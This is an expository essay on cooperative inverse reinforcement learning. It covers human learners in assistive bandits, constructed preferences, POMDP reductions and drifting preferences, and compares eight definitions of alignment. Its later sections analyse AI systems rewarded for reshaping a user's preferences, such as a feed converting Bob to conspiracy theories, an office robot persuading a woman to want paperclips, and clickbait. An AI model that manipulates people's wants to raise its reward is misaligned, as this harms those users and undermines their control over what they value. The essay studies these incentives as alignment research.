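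The same robot can fail permanently if the human is still learning. The proof uses two arms, and the human already knows the average reward of one. She may have bad luck with the other arm at first and ask for the familiar one. Once the robot agrees, neither gets new evidence, and they repeat the choice forever. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls this the main result, because the robot may stop the human from finding out what she likes. If the woman sometimes ordered coffee out of curiosity, she would eventually correct her mistake on her own, unless the robot treated those orders as slips and brought tea.

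If the human asks most often for the arm with the best record, a robot can do better by usually pulling the arm she has requested most. It also pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping. Their average regret per round then falls to zero. In the café, the robot will sometimes bring her coffee when she asked for tea.

### Why a good learner may be harder to help

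A robot that can't see rewards has to work out from the human's requests how much she liked things, and some ways of learning reveal more than others. Under a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift, she asks for the same drink again if she liked the last one, and otherwise she switches. On her own, someone with this rule orders coffee, the better drink, only about 71% of the time, because she abandons it after every bad cup. She never settles on coffee, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of orders.

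This behavior works very well if the robot knows her rule. The robot can infer from each order whether she liked the last cup, so it has all the information it would have had from seeing the rewards. It can then follow any bandit strategy, including the best one. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret anyone could achieve alone when rewards are either 0 or 1.

A more careful learner who has enjoyed 30 out of 40 coffees doesn't change her order because of one bad cup. This is sensible when she is alone, but the robot never learns about the bad cup. More generally, the robot can't reliably find the best arm unless her requests carry enough information about which one it is. With four arms, a robot that picks the right one at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of information from her.

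Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation, with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to play the robot against several rules for the human, and compared the total reward with what the human got alone:

| How the human chooses | Robot trained on her actual rule | Robot trained on a human who knows θ |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with a random choice 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
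| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might still turn out well, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal when alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the robot's help, the learner using win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The learner using the Gittins index had little room to improve and did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot. Across the rules they tried, the more the first five requests revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with help (correlation −0.82).

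A robot that wrongly assumed the human knew θ did more harm than good under four of the five rules. Under three of the rules, an observer with this assumption was also further from the true θ after watching only five choices than before watching any. Assuming the wrong kind of learning was usually less harmful, but not always safe. For example, a robot trained on win-stay-lose-shift left the learner in the first row 0.60 worse off.

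In another version, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets the human choose. The trained robot began by pulling different arms so that the human could experience them, then watched which arm she chose, and finally pulled that arm itself. A robot trained on a human who already knew θ skipped the first stage.

Each of these humans was an algorithm that followed the same rule whatever the robot did. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, paired real people with artificial agents. A person could perform much better with an agent slightly better than her, but much worse with one that was equally good. People may therefore change how they learn when they have a helper, and a robot that assumed they still followed their old rule would misinterpret their behavior.

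A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), makes the variance of each arm observable, as a step towards more complex human policies. But Chan writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the work. He thinks models of this kind were too hard to apply to large AI systems and wishes the paper had included a simple application to data from real people.

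### What one can learn from a learner

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulate people in environments that, unlike a bandit, have a changing world state. These people learn how the world works as well as what they like. Giles and Chan compare how much a robot can infer from these learners and from stationary demonstrators, who behave in the same noisy but near-optimal way throughout.

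In the simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the results swap. If they swap half the time, the action makes no difference, so a stationary demonstrator who knows this reveals nothing about her preference by choosing one. A learner who gets an apple and repeats the action reveals that she liked the apple, because she mistakenly thinks the action makes another apple more likely. When the actions are reliable, the stationary demonstrator is more informative than the learner.

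Giles and Chan then used a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. Learners could reveal more about the reward than stationary demonstrators when both chose quite noisily, and less when both chose more reliably. An expert's choices show the robot only how to get the most reward. A learner also reacts to mediocre and bad outcomes, so the robot finds out about things an expert would avoid.

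Robots lost most of this information if they assumed that the person was not learning. Such a robot initially gave the true reward function a probability of 4%, and barely more after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Robots that expected the person to learn but had one detail of the learning rule wrong usually did much better.

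Giles and Chan built four reward functions that differ only in shaping bonuses of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell studied. A stationary demonstrator behaves identically under all four, while a learner's behaviour eventually reveals which one she has. But a robot that maximises expected reward gains nothing by telling the four apart, because such bonuses never change which behaviour is best. The grid results don't have this weakness, though they also come only from simulation.

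More recent theoretical work distinguishes learning the human's best option from learning the rest of θ. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average regret falls to zero. A robot can do nearly as well as she does by copying her last action, but the researchers prove that no method can guarantee recovering her reward function, even after watching her forever. For example, two people may both settle on coffee, although one finds tea almost as good and the other can't stand it. The difference matters if the café runs out of coffee and the robot has to decide whether to bring tea or walk to the next café.

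The robot's prospects improve if her estimates approach the truth and she keeps choosing noisily, with probabilities that depend on how good each option seems to her. Suppose her reliability β is 5, and the average reward is 0.8 for coffee and 0.5 for the other option. She will eventually order coffee about 82% of the time, and a robot that knows β can infer the gap of 0.3 from that frequency. If it thinks β is 10, it will infer a gap of only 0.15. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that averaging her choices works in general, provided that the robot also knows the sum of the rewards.

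The human therefore doesn't need to know θ, but the robot needs to know a good deal about how she learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning algorithm and its learning rate. These assumptions are reasonable when the learner is a computer program, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a person.

### The effort of finding out

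Some parts of θ take more work to discover than tasting a drink. Chan mentions that one of his original examples was a person who can't tell whether a course of action is good until she has thought about it and become less confused. CIRL could treat thinking as an action that lowers the reward, since R takes the human's action as an input. But the human in CIRL already observes θ, so she would have no reason to think about what she wants.

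Sometimes working out θ isn't worth the human's time. In the earlier choice between 90 staples and 91 paperclips, knowing θ was worth about 4.3 to the robot. If the woman needs an afternoon to work out her exact exchange rate, and she values the afternoon at more than 4.3, she does better to leave the robot uncertain.

Effort also affects what a robot can infer from her answers. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to a design, which the user accepts or rejects. The probability that she accepts is

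σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. ΔV is how much better the proposal is by her own standards, d is how far it departs from the current design, and g(d) is how hard that makes it to evaluate. ρ measures how much this difficulty deters her, and κ how decisively she responds.

Let κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d². She accepts a small change with d = 1 that is worth 1 to her 62% of the time. A reorganisation with d = 3 is worth 4 to her, but she accepts it only 38% of the time. A robot that ignores effort would conclude from her refusals that the reorganisation makes things worse for her.

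Zhu and colleagues prove, under fairly general conditions, that to learn how much effort deters her, the assistant should sometimes make proposals she will probably reject. In their illustration, ΔV equals the distance d, and the other settings are the ones above. The most informative proposal then lies at a distance of about 3, where she accepts roughly one time in six. Their model has separate parameters for her preferences and her difficulty in evaluating proposals, so it fits the view that she has a definite θ and only needs effort to consult it.

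In other recent work, people also have imperfect access to what they want. In an experiment on choices between risky options, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that saw a person's past choices with agents that got written instructions from her. About half of the subjects conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and the rest equally well through both. This suggests that many people can act on preferences they struggle to put into words. That is not a problem for CIRL, since the robot can learn from actions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human has a utility function but reports it with noise and can't find good options on her own. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) distinguishes a user's immediate evaluation of an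 action from her reflective one, so its approach could record both the hour on the news feed and the regret about it.

### When there is nothing yet to know

In all these models, the answer exists before the human finds it. The probability that coffee will please her is already 0.8 before her first cup. But for some questions, she may have no preference until something makes her form one.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a view of this kind. On his account, a person has many partial models of the world, each with clear preferences inside it. What she says she wants is a simplification of whichever model she has in mind, and it makes sense mainly in familiar situations. Her full reward function doesn't exist until a process he calls synthesis combines the partial models.

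Whether the human knows θ affects what a robot should do when she sounds certain. Suppose she says she wants paperclips, and the robot asks if she is sure. She says yes. A robot that assumes she knows θ has little reason to ask anything more. A robot that expects her answer to come from a partial model will ask about unusual cases, such as having so many paperclips that they block the corridor.

Synthesis needs a rule for combining the models, and the result can depend on the rule. Suppose the woman's preferences correspond to θ = 0.6 when she thinks about filing and θ = 0.3 when she thinks about binding booklets. Weighting the two equally gives 0.45, so the robot should make the mixed batch. If booklets count twice as much as filing, the result is 0.4 and the robot should make 90 staples. She may never have considered how to weigh the two, so the robot may not be able to find the right weights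 by observing her more closely.

Psychologists have evidence that people form some preferences while answering a question. Starting in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet was very likely to win a small amount, and the other had a lower chance of a much larger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose, and more on the size of the prize when they name a price.

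A robot would infer opposite rankings depending on whether it asked these people to choose or to give prices. The reversal could still be an error in reporting a ranking they already had. But it is systematic, and neither question is obviously the right one to ask, so it is harder to say which answer is wrong.

Learning a taste and constructing one should look different over time. If the woman is discovering her taste in drinks, the order in which she tries them will stop mattering once she has had enough of each. If she is partly creating it, someone just like her who started with tea might end up with a different taste, without either of them having made a mistake. It may be impossible to tell from a single life which has happened.

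### What a defender of a fixed θ can say

The easiest objection to answer is that the human may not know θ. θ can stay fixed while she learns about it, as the bandit model shows. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that static preferences that a person discovers over time give a richer class of problems, closer to the real one. These problems are also more complex. A CIRL robot needs a probability distribution over θ, but once the human is learning, it also needs one over her beliefs about θ. Chan recalls that the CIRL examples were small enough to solve explicitly, whereas he had to train a neural network for his model.

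A defender can also treat a fully informed human as a best case. Someone who knows θ can always act as if she didn't, so the best team with an informed human does at least as well as the best team with an uninformed one. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that if the robot still doesn't know some part of the objective under the best pair of strategies, people need to give it more information before they deploy it. So even if no real person knows θ, CIRL can identify problems that people can't solve, though it can't show that they will solve the others.

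Constructed preferences need a different reply, because there may be no θ for the human to learn. The defender can say that θ is the ranking the human would reach through a process of reflection with fixed rules for which questions to ask and how to weigh the answers. That ranking could be settled in advance even if she hasn't reached it yet. But someone has to choose the process, and in the office that choice decides between the mixed batch and 90 staples. Or the defender can let θ describe how the human would answer every possible question, in every wording and order. This description might well be fixed, but it would contain several conflicting rankings of the batches, and the robot would still need a way to choose which one to act on.

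## What a fixed parameter makes possible

People's wants change, but holding θ fixed gives the robot a single target for its evidence and provides a single standard for judging how well the robot did. Two results that make the game easier to solve depend mainly on the human seeing θ, and they would still hold if θ drifted in a way that nobody could influence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to reduce the game to a planning problem for one decision-maker, and Malik and colleagues made that problem much smaller.

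### One planner instead of two

Cooperative games are very hard to solve when the players see different things, because each player has to consider what the other may have seen and what the other may believe about her. The general model for such games is the decentralised POMDP. Solving one is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

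Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce CIRL to a POMDP using a method by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists the action to take for each thing she might privately know. In most games of this kind, the players' private information grows with every observation, so the coordinator has to allow for every history they might have had. In CIRL, the human sees θ at the start and neither player has any other private information, so the coordinator's POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each pair of a world state and a parameter value.

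A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, because the robot can't act as a coordinator whose actions include a rule for the human. Hadfield-Menell gives the missing step in his dissertation. Each player can run a copy of the coordinator, and the copies always give the same output because they use only public information. The robot carries out its part of the output, and the human applies the rule to her θ.

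In any POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally by using only the current probabilities of the hidden states. Both players can see the world state, so here the only uncertain part is θ. If δ is the human's decision rule and she takes action aᴴ, the robot's new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and 0 otherwise.

In the office, "two staples if θ is below 41/92" is part of such a rule. When the robot sees two staples, it rules out every higher value and can forget what she did. This saves a lot of memory in longer games. If each player has five actions, there are about 10²⁸ possible action histories after 20 steps, but with ten values of θ, the robot's belief is only ten probabilities.

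This result is about the best pair of strategies, so it assumes that the human follows the agreed plan. A real person might act out of habit, for example by repeating whatever she made last time, and the robot would then also need to remember what she made. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a human to follow a coordinator's policy, although they think the solutions might help train people to teach.

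The reduced problem can still be very large. A game with 100 world states, ten values of θ and five human actions has only 1,000 hidden states. But a decision rule assigns one of the five actions to each value of θ, so the coordinator has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules to choose from at every step. If the robot also has five actions, there are nearly 49 million combinations of rule and robot action.

### Removing the exponential factor

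Malik and colleagues found that a planner doesn't need to search through these rules. Their method works backwards from the end of the game, as standard POMDP algorithms do. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ the human might take. For each plan it considers, the method stores a table α of the plan's value in each world state under each θ.

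Because the human knows θ, she knows which entry of the table applies to her. Once the robot's plan is fixed, she can work out what each of her actions would lead to and choose the best one. What she would do under one value of θ has no effect on what is best under another, so the planner can find each choice separately:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of [R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)]

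where the sum runs over the next states s′. In the example, the planner compares five actions for each of ten parameter values, or 50 in all, for each world state and plan. It no longer has to consider 9.8 million rules, and the only actions left to search over are the robot's five. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each step of the algorithm needs less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

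The new version of value iteration was tested on the cooking game, where θ is a recipe. With two ingredients, the standard version took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, while the new version took 0.07 and 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard version ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard version did not finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

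The same idea speeds up approximate algorithms. One of them, point-based value iteration, plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version had found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version had reached the maximum of 0.9025. The largest cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved had around 10¹⁰ states but were still far simpler than most things people want help with.

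The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the robot knows how her choices depend on the value of her options. The planner then replaces the maximum with an average over her likely actions. In simulations with four recipes, the pair prepared the right dish about 94% of the time when the human was rational and chose her actions to teach the robot. If she also made random errors, this fell only to 91%. When the human acted as if she were alone, the pair succeeded 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she made random errors. In one solution, a human teaches the robot that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing on her first turn, because any useful ingredient might also suggest soup.

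Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, which they call very preliminary. Each participant worked with a robot that expected teaching and with one that didn't, and knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes, but ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The experimenters told the participants which recipe to make, so θ was fixed and known by design.

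### If θ drifts

Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues consider a changing θ, but we can work out what would happen from their definitions. Suppose θ changes between steps according to a rule K(θ′ | θ) that both players know and no action affects. The human always sees the current value, θₜ, and the reward at each step depends on it.

When θ changes over time, the coordinator loses nothing by giving the human rules that depend only on the current value, θₜ. With ten values of θ, she may have seen any of 10¹⁰ sequences after ten steps. But for any policy the robot might follow, she faces an ordinary MDP whose state is the public history together with θₜ. These determine the current reward and the probabilities of everything that follows, so she has a best response that ignores her earlier values. With these rules, the hidden state is (s, θₜ), which still has |S|·|Θ|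 possible values.

The robot's belief is also still all it needs. It now updates in two stages, first ruling out values that don't fit her action and then allowing for drift:

b′(θ′) ∝ Σ K(θ′ | θ) b(θ), summed over the values of θ with δ(θ) = aᴴ.

Malik and colleagues' shortcut also works when θ can change. In their equations, the assumption that θ is fixed appears only as a factor that equals 1 if θ′ = θ and 0 otherwise. Replacing this factor with K means that the planner averages over the possible next values of θ. The human still knows which entry of the table applies to her now, so the planner can still find her best action for each value of θ separately, and the shortcut reduces computation by as much as before.

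But the human has to see θₜ. If she has to discover it by experience, the robot also needs to track her beliefs. Both players also need to know K. If neither does, earlier values of θ are evidence about how it changes, and she can no longer ignore them. Reducing a game to a POMDP isn't unique to CIRL. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the CIRL framework and carries out a similar reduction for a general version of its own problem.

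### Evidence about one target

A fixed θ matters more for how much the robot can eventually learn. Suppose that every week the robot makes its batch first, and the human then makes either two staples or two paperclips. Her θ is equally likely at the start to be 0.3 or 0.7, and she picks the item she values more 80% of the time. If θ is fixed and she makes staples ten weeks in a row, the odds that θ is 0.3 are about a million to one (4¹⁰). The robot will then make 90 staples, which is almost certainly the right choice and is worth 63 to her if θ is 0.3.

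Now suppose θ has a 10% chance of switching to the other value between weeks. Old observations gradually lose their relevance, so however many weeks in a row she makes staples, the robot never becomes more than about 87% sure of her current θ before making its next batch. It should still make 90 staples, but if θ has changed to 0.7, they are worth only 27, whereas 90 paperclips would be worth 63. So even after a very long run of staples, the robot expects to lose about 4.6 a week compared with a robot that could see θ. With a fixed θ, this loss shrinks towards zero.

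*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* contains a more general result that depends on a fixed reward function. In each episode, a learner announces its policy and the human responds as well as she can. The learner then keeps only the reward functions under which all her responses so far would have been optimal. In one test, the learner unlocks doors in a grid while the human steers a cart towards rewards whose positions are hidden from the learner. The learner's regret fell sharply after a few episodes, because each new arrangement of doors revealed something different about the same rewards.

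If the learner could put the person in any environment, one well-chosen episode would reveal her reward function up to its zero point and unit. Under weaker conditions, the learner's average regret still falls to zero with probability 1. One condition is that any reward function that would make the learner act badly must also sometimes predict her response incorrectly. The proof permanently rules out such reward functions, so it relies on hers staying fixed. If hers changed between episodes, her old responses could rule out her current one.

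*General cooperative inverse RL convergence*, a technical note from a workshop on preference specification, proves that both players' strategies approach an equilibrium, even if neither player can see everything that happens. The proof assumes that the human's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run, and that if the robot keeps misjudging how well it is doing, the human must keep missing some better course of action, such as teaching it. The note calls these conditions arguably very strong. The proof also requires the robot's prior to include the true reward function. The equilibrium need not be the best one available.

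### The true value must be in Θ

In the formal definition of CIRL, nature draws θ from a distribution that both players know, so the true value is always in Θ. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper found it strange that both players would know this distribution and suggested treating it as the robot's prior belief. This is closer to how a designer would use the model. But then the true θ may not be among the values the robot considers, in which case the robot would give it zero probability whatever the evidence.

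Suppose the robot in the weekly example still considers only 0.3 and 0.7, but the human's θ is 0.5 and never changes. She is indifferent between two staples and two paperclips, so she tosses a coin. The robot treats each pair of staples as four-to-one evidence for 0.3 and each pair of paperclips as four-to-one evidence for 0.7. Its belief depends only on the difference between the two counts, which follows a random walk. The robot will therefore be nearly certain of 0.3 at some times and nearly certain of 0.7 at others, and it will never settle on either.

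The robot makes the mixed batch only in weeks when the two counts are exactly equal, and these become rarer over time. In all other weeks it makes 90 of one item, worth 45, when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. Its average loss therefore approaches 5 a week, even though θ is fixed and the robot keeps receiving evidence. Hadfield-Menell proves a related result, that robots whose models leave out something the person cares about continue to choose suboptimal actions with positive probability forever.

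### Measuring regret

Regret also needs a standard of comparison. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation experiment, the standard is the θ that the experimenters drew for each of the 500 trials. Each weight in θ lies between −1 and 1 and applies to a feature centred on one place on the map. After the demonstration, the robot starts from a random position.

An expert demonstrator goes to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator picks the path τ with the highest value of

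θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the path collects. φ_θ is the list that the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up in order to teach. In one example with two places of high reward, the instructive path visits both.

Besides regret, Hadfield-Menell reports two other measures of error in his dissertation, and lower numbers are better on all three:

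| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly. With ten features, the robot's estimate of the rewards improved by only about 13%, while its regret fell by almost three quarters. A robot can therefore learn to act well without learning θ accurately. This makes CIRL more promising as a way of getting help, but the robot's estimate may still be a poor guide to a person's values.

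All three measures compare the robot's estimate with one true θ, and the instructive demonstrator uses the same θ to choose a path. If θ changed between the demonstration and the robot's turn, each trial would have more than one possible regret. In the office, for example, suppose the human has θ = 0.3 when she makes two staples and θ = 0.7 by the time the robot delivers 90 more. The robot's regret is 0 under the first value and 36 under the second.

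### No incentive to change θ

If no action can change θ, the robot can't earn more reward by making the human easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define this kind of incentive precisely in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their baseline is the probability of each sequence of values a person's θ could take if the AI system did nothing. A policy influences the person's reward function if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person's reward function.

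In CIRL, θ keeps its initial value whatever the robot does, so no policy can influence it and the robot can have no incentive to do so. The robot may still affect what the human does, for example by giving her a reason to teach, but this doesn't change θ. The same holds if θ drifts by the rule K, because the probability of each sequence of values still doesn't depend on the robot. So the incentive is absent whenever no action affects θ, even if θ changes over time. This is a property of the model and may not hold in the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a person's wants respond to an AI system, a designer who treats them as fixed may end up rewarding the system for changing them.

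If θ is constant, the total reward is the same whether each step is scored by the human's initial θ, her θ at that step or her final θ, so there is no need to choose among them. If θ drifts, the totals can differ. The POMDP for a drifting θ used the current value at each step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They point out that adding θ to the state, as that POMDP does, doesn't resolve which value should count. If the human orders staples on Monday with θ = 0.3 and uses them on Friday with θ = 0.7, a planner can work out the best batch for either value, but someone still has to choose which value to use.

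## Preferences that change, and whether a fixed parameter can describe them

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Hadfield-Menell left open the mathematical question of whether a problem with changing preferences can always be turned into one with fixed preferences. If it can, holding θ fixed would rule out less than it seems to, because a changing taste could come from something underneath that stays the same. There are at least three ways to attempt this conversion, and each relies on the assumption that the robot or the human knows something that real ones usually don't.

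### Three rewritings

Suppose the woman in the office wants mostly staples this month and mostly paperclips next month. Let w be the weight she currently puts on a paperclip, with 1−w on a staple.

The designer could make w part of the world state, like the number of staples in the cupboard. The reward for p paperclips and q staples would then follow the same formula every month, wp + (1−w)q, even if w changed. But the robot would see her taste directly and have nothing left to learn. If the designer hides w from the robot, the game is no longer CIRL, and both players still have to know how everything the robot does affects w.

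Another option is to let θ be a list of all the tastes she will ever have, one for each step. Nature draws the whole list at the start, and it doesn't change after that. Since the human in CIRL sees θ before her first move, she has to know on Monday what she will want on Friday. Suppose her weight on paperclips is 0.3 on Monday, when she makes two items, and will be 0.7 on Friday, when the robot delivers 90 more. If she didn't foresee the change, she would make two staples on Monday, because they are worth 1.4 to her that day and two paperclips only 0.6. If she did foresee it, she would make two paperclips to tell the robot what to bring, because on Friday 90 paperclips will be worth 63 to her and 90 staples only 27.

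The list also cannot describe a taste that the robot has changed, because Nature completes the list before anyone acts and no action can alter an entry. It can still describe a taste that drifts by itself.

θ can describe both if it is a rule that takes everything she has experienced so far and returns her current taste, such as "0.5, or 1 if someone has given her the sales talk for paperclips". The rule stays the same while her taste changes, and the world state records her experiences. But she now has to know the rule, which means knowing how she would respond to anything that could happen to her, including things she can't yet imagine. There are also a huge number of possible rules. Ten yes-or-no experiences make 1,024 possible histories, and if each history can lead to either of two tastes, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. One could drop the assumption that she knows the rule, as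 the bandit models do for her taste in drinks, and the robot would then be learning from someone who is still finding out how she changes.

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They start with any method of scoring a complete history, including the person's tastes along the way. They then add the history so far to the state and set the reward to zero at every step except the last, where the reward is the score of the whole history. A policy is optimal in this new problem, which has a single fixed reward function, exactly when it is optimal in the original one. The planner in their proof observes the person's tastes, so the result doesn't produce a CIRL game. But mathematically, the answer to Hadfield-Menell's question is yes, provided that someone has already decided how to score a history in which tastes change.

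### Persuading her to want paperclips

That decision can matter more than anything the robot learns. At θ = 0.5, the robot's best output in the office is the mixed batch, worth 50. Now suppose the robot can first persuade the woman, without fail and without any loss of reward, that only paperclips matter. Ninety paperclips are then worth 90 by her new preferences and 45 by her old ones.

If θ is the rule "0.5 before the talk, 1 after it", and both players know it, there are still at least two candidates for R. One uses the taste she has when the batch arrives, and a robot that maximises it will give the talk and make 90 paperclips. The other uses the taste she would have had without the talk, and a robot that maximises it will make the mixed batch and gain nothing by persuading her. Both reward functions have the same fixed parameter, so the robot can know exactly how she responds to persuasion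 without knowing which function to maximise. Hadfield-Menell said in the same interview that it is philosophically unclear what the right thing to do is when preferences change.

For most people, whether her old taste should still count would depend on how the robot talked her out of it. They would let the new taste count if the robot had truthfully told her that staples keep jamming the shredder and that her colleagues stopped using them a year ago. They would not if it had played her a jingle on a loop for a month, even though the numbers describing her tastes are the same in both cases.

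### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues built their 2024 model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), to study such choices. It differs from CIRL in its transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probabilities of both the next state and the next θ, so the AI system's action a can change θ. The system is the only decision-maker, and Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that it knows all the reward functions and how they change.

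Each reward function also scores steps when the person has a different θ, so someone can have a view now about how a system should treat him after he has changed. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before he believes in them, he gives −100 to every step where the system shows him one and 10 to every step where it leaves him alone. One exposure converts him, and he then gives 100 to every step with further exposure and −100 to every step without it. If the system stops showing him the theories, he returns to his original view.

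Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time. Over three steps, exposing him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so it leaves him alone. For cases with two tastes and a permanent change, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy will cause the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

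They compare eight definitions of what it means for a system to be aligned with someone whose θ can change. Applied to the office, where her taste stays at 0.5 unless the robot persuades her, they give these results:

| Definition | What counts | What the office robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste at each step | Persuades her and makes 90 paperclips |
| Final reward | Her taste at the end, applied to every step | Persuades her and makes 90 paperclips |
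| Initial reward | Her taste at the start, applied to every step | Makes the mixed batch |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes she would have had if the system had done nothing | Makes the mixed batch |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at each step, but the system may not alter how her tastes develop | Makes the mixed batch |
| Myopic reward | Her current taste, looking only one step ahead | Has no reason to persuade her |
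| Privileged reward | One taste that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could come to have must rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction | Makes the mixed batch, if that is what inaction means |

Carroll and colleagues show that maximising initial reward isn't safe, although the office example makes it look safe. They adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that maximises reward according to his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his new preferences assign it a reward of −10 per step. The change in his preferences is a side effect of pursuing what he wanted before. Maximising natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system he would have kept his ambition. Maximising initial reward can also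 lock preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his reward function, it will keep him believing in them.

Looking only one step ahead prevents influence that takes several steps to increase reward, but not influence that increases it immediately. A misleading headline, for example, gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. YouTube explored planning over longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait.

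Only two of the eight definitions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, reliably prevent unwanted influence, and both may forbid too much. Suppose Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to do the same next time, even if she objects. Constrained real-time reward forbids the nudge because it would change her θ, and ParetoUD forbids it because the tired Diana prefers inaction.

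ParetoUD requires a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", meaning no worse than inaction by any reachable taste. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among such policies, meaning that no other one is better by some taste and worse by none. In the office, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means making the usual mixed batch, 90 paperclips fail, because they are worth 45 by her old taste and the mixed batch is worth 50. If it means making nothing, both batches pass, because each is better than nothing by both tastes and neither is better than the other by both.

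Diana's case has exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, so no formula that uses only those numbers can make the trainer nudge Diana and the feed leave Bob alone. One can reply that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the influence works by giving reasons or by wearing someone down. Carroll and colleagues accept part of this, and suggest letting people's reward functions score changes in their own tastes. That would help with Bob if he objects to being converted, but he might approve once converted, and the designer would again have to choose between his earlier and later views.

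They conclude that designers face a trade-off between adding value only where it is uncontroversial and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Doubts about one true reward function

A defender of a fixed θ can say that Diana has one true reward function, which values her fitness and her rest in definite proportions, and that she only reports it badly when she is tired. On this view, her preferences when rested and when tired do not conflict, and the trainer should serve the true function.

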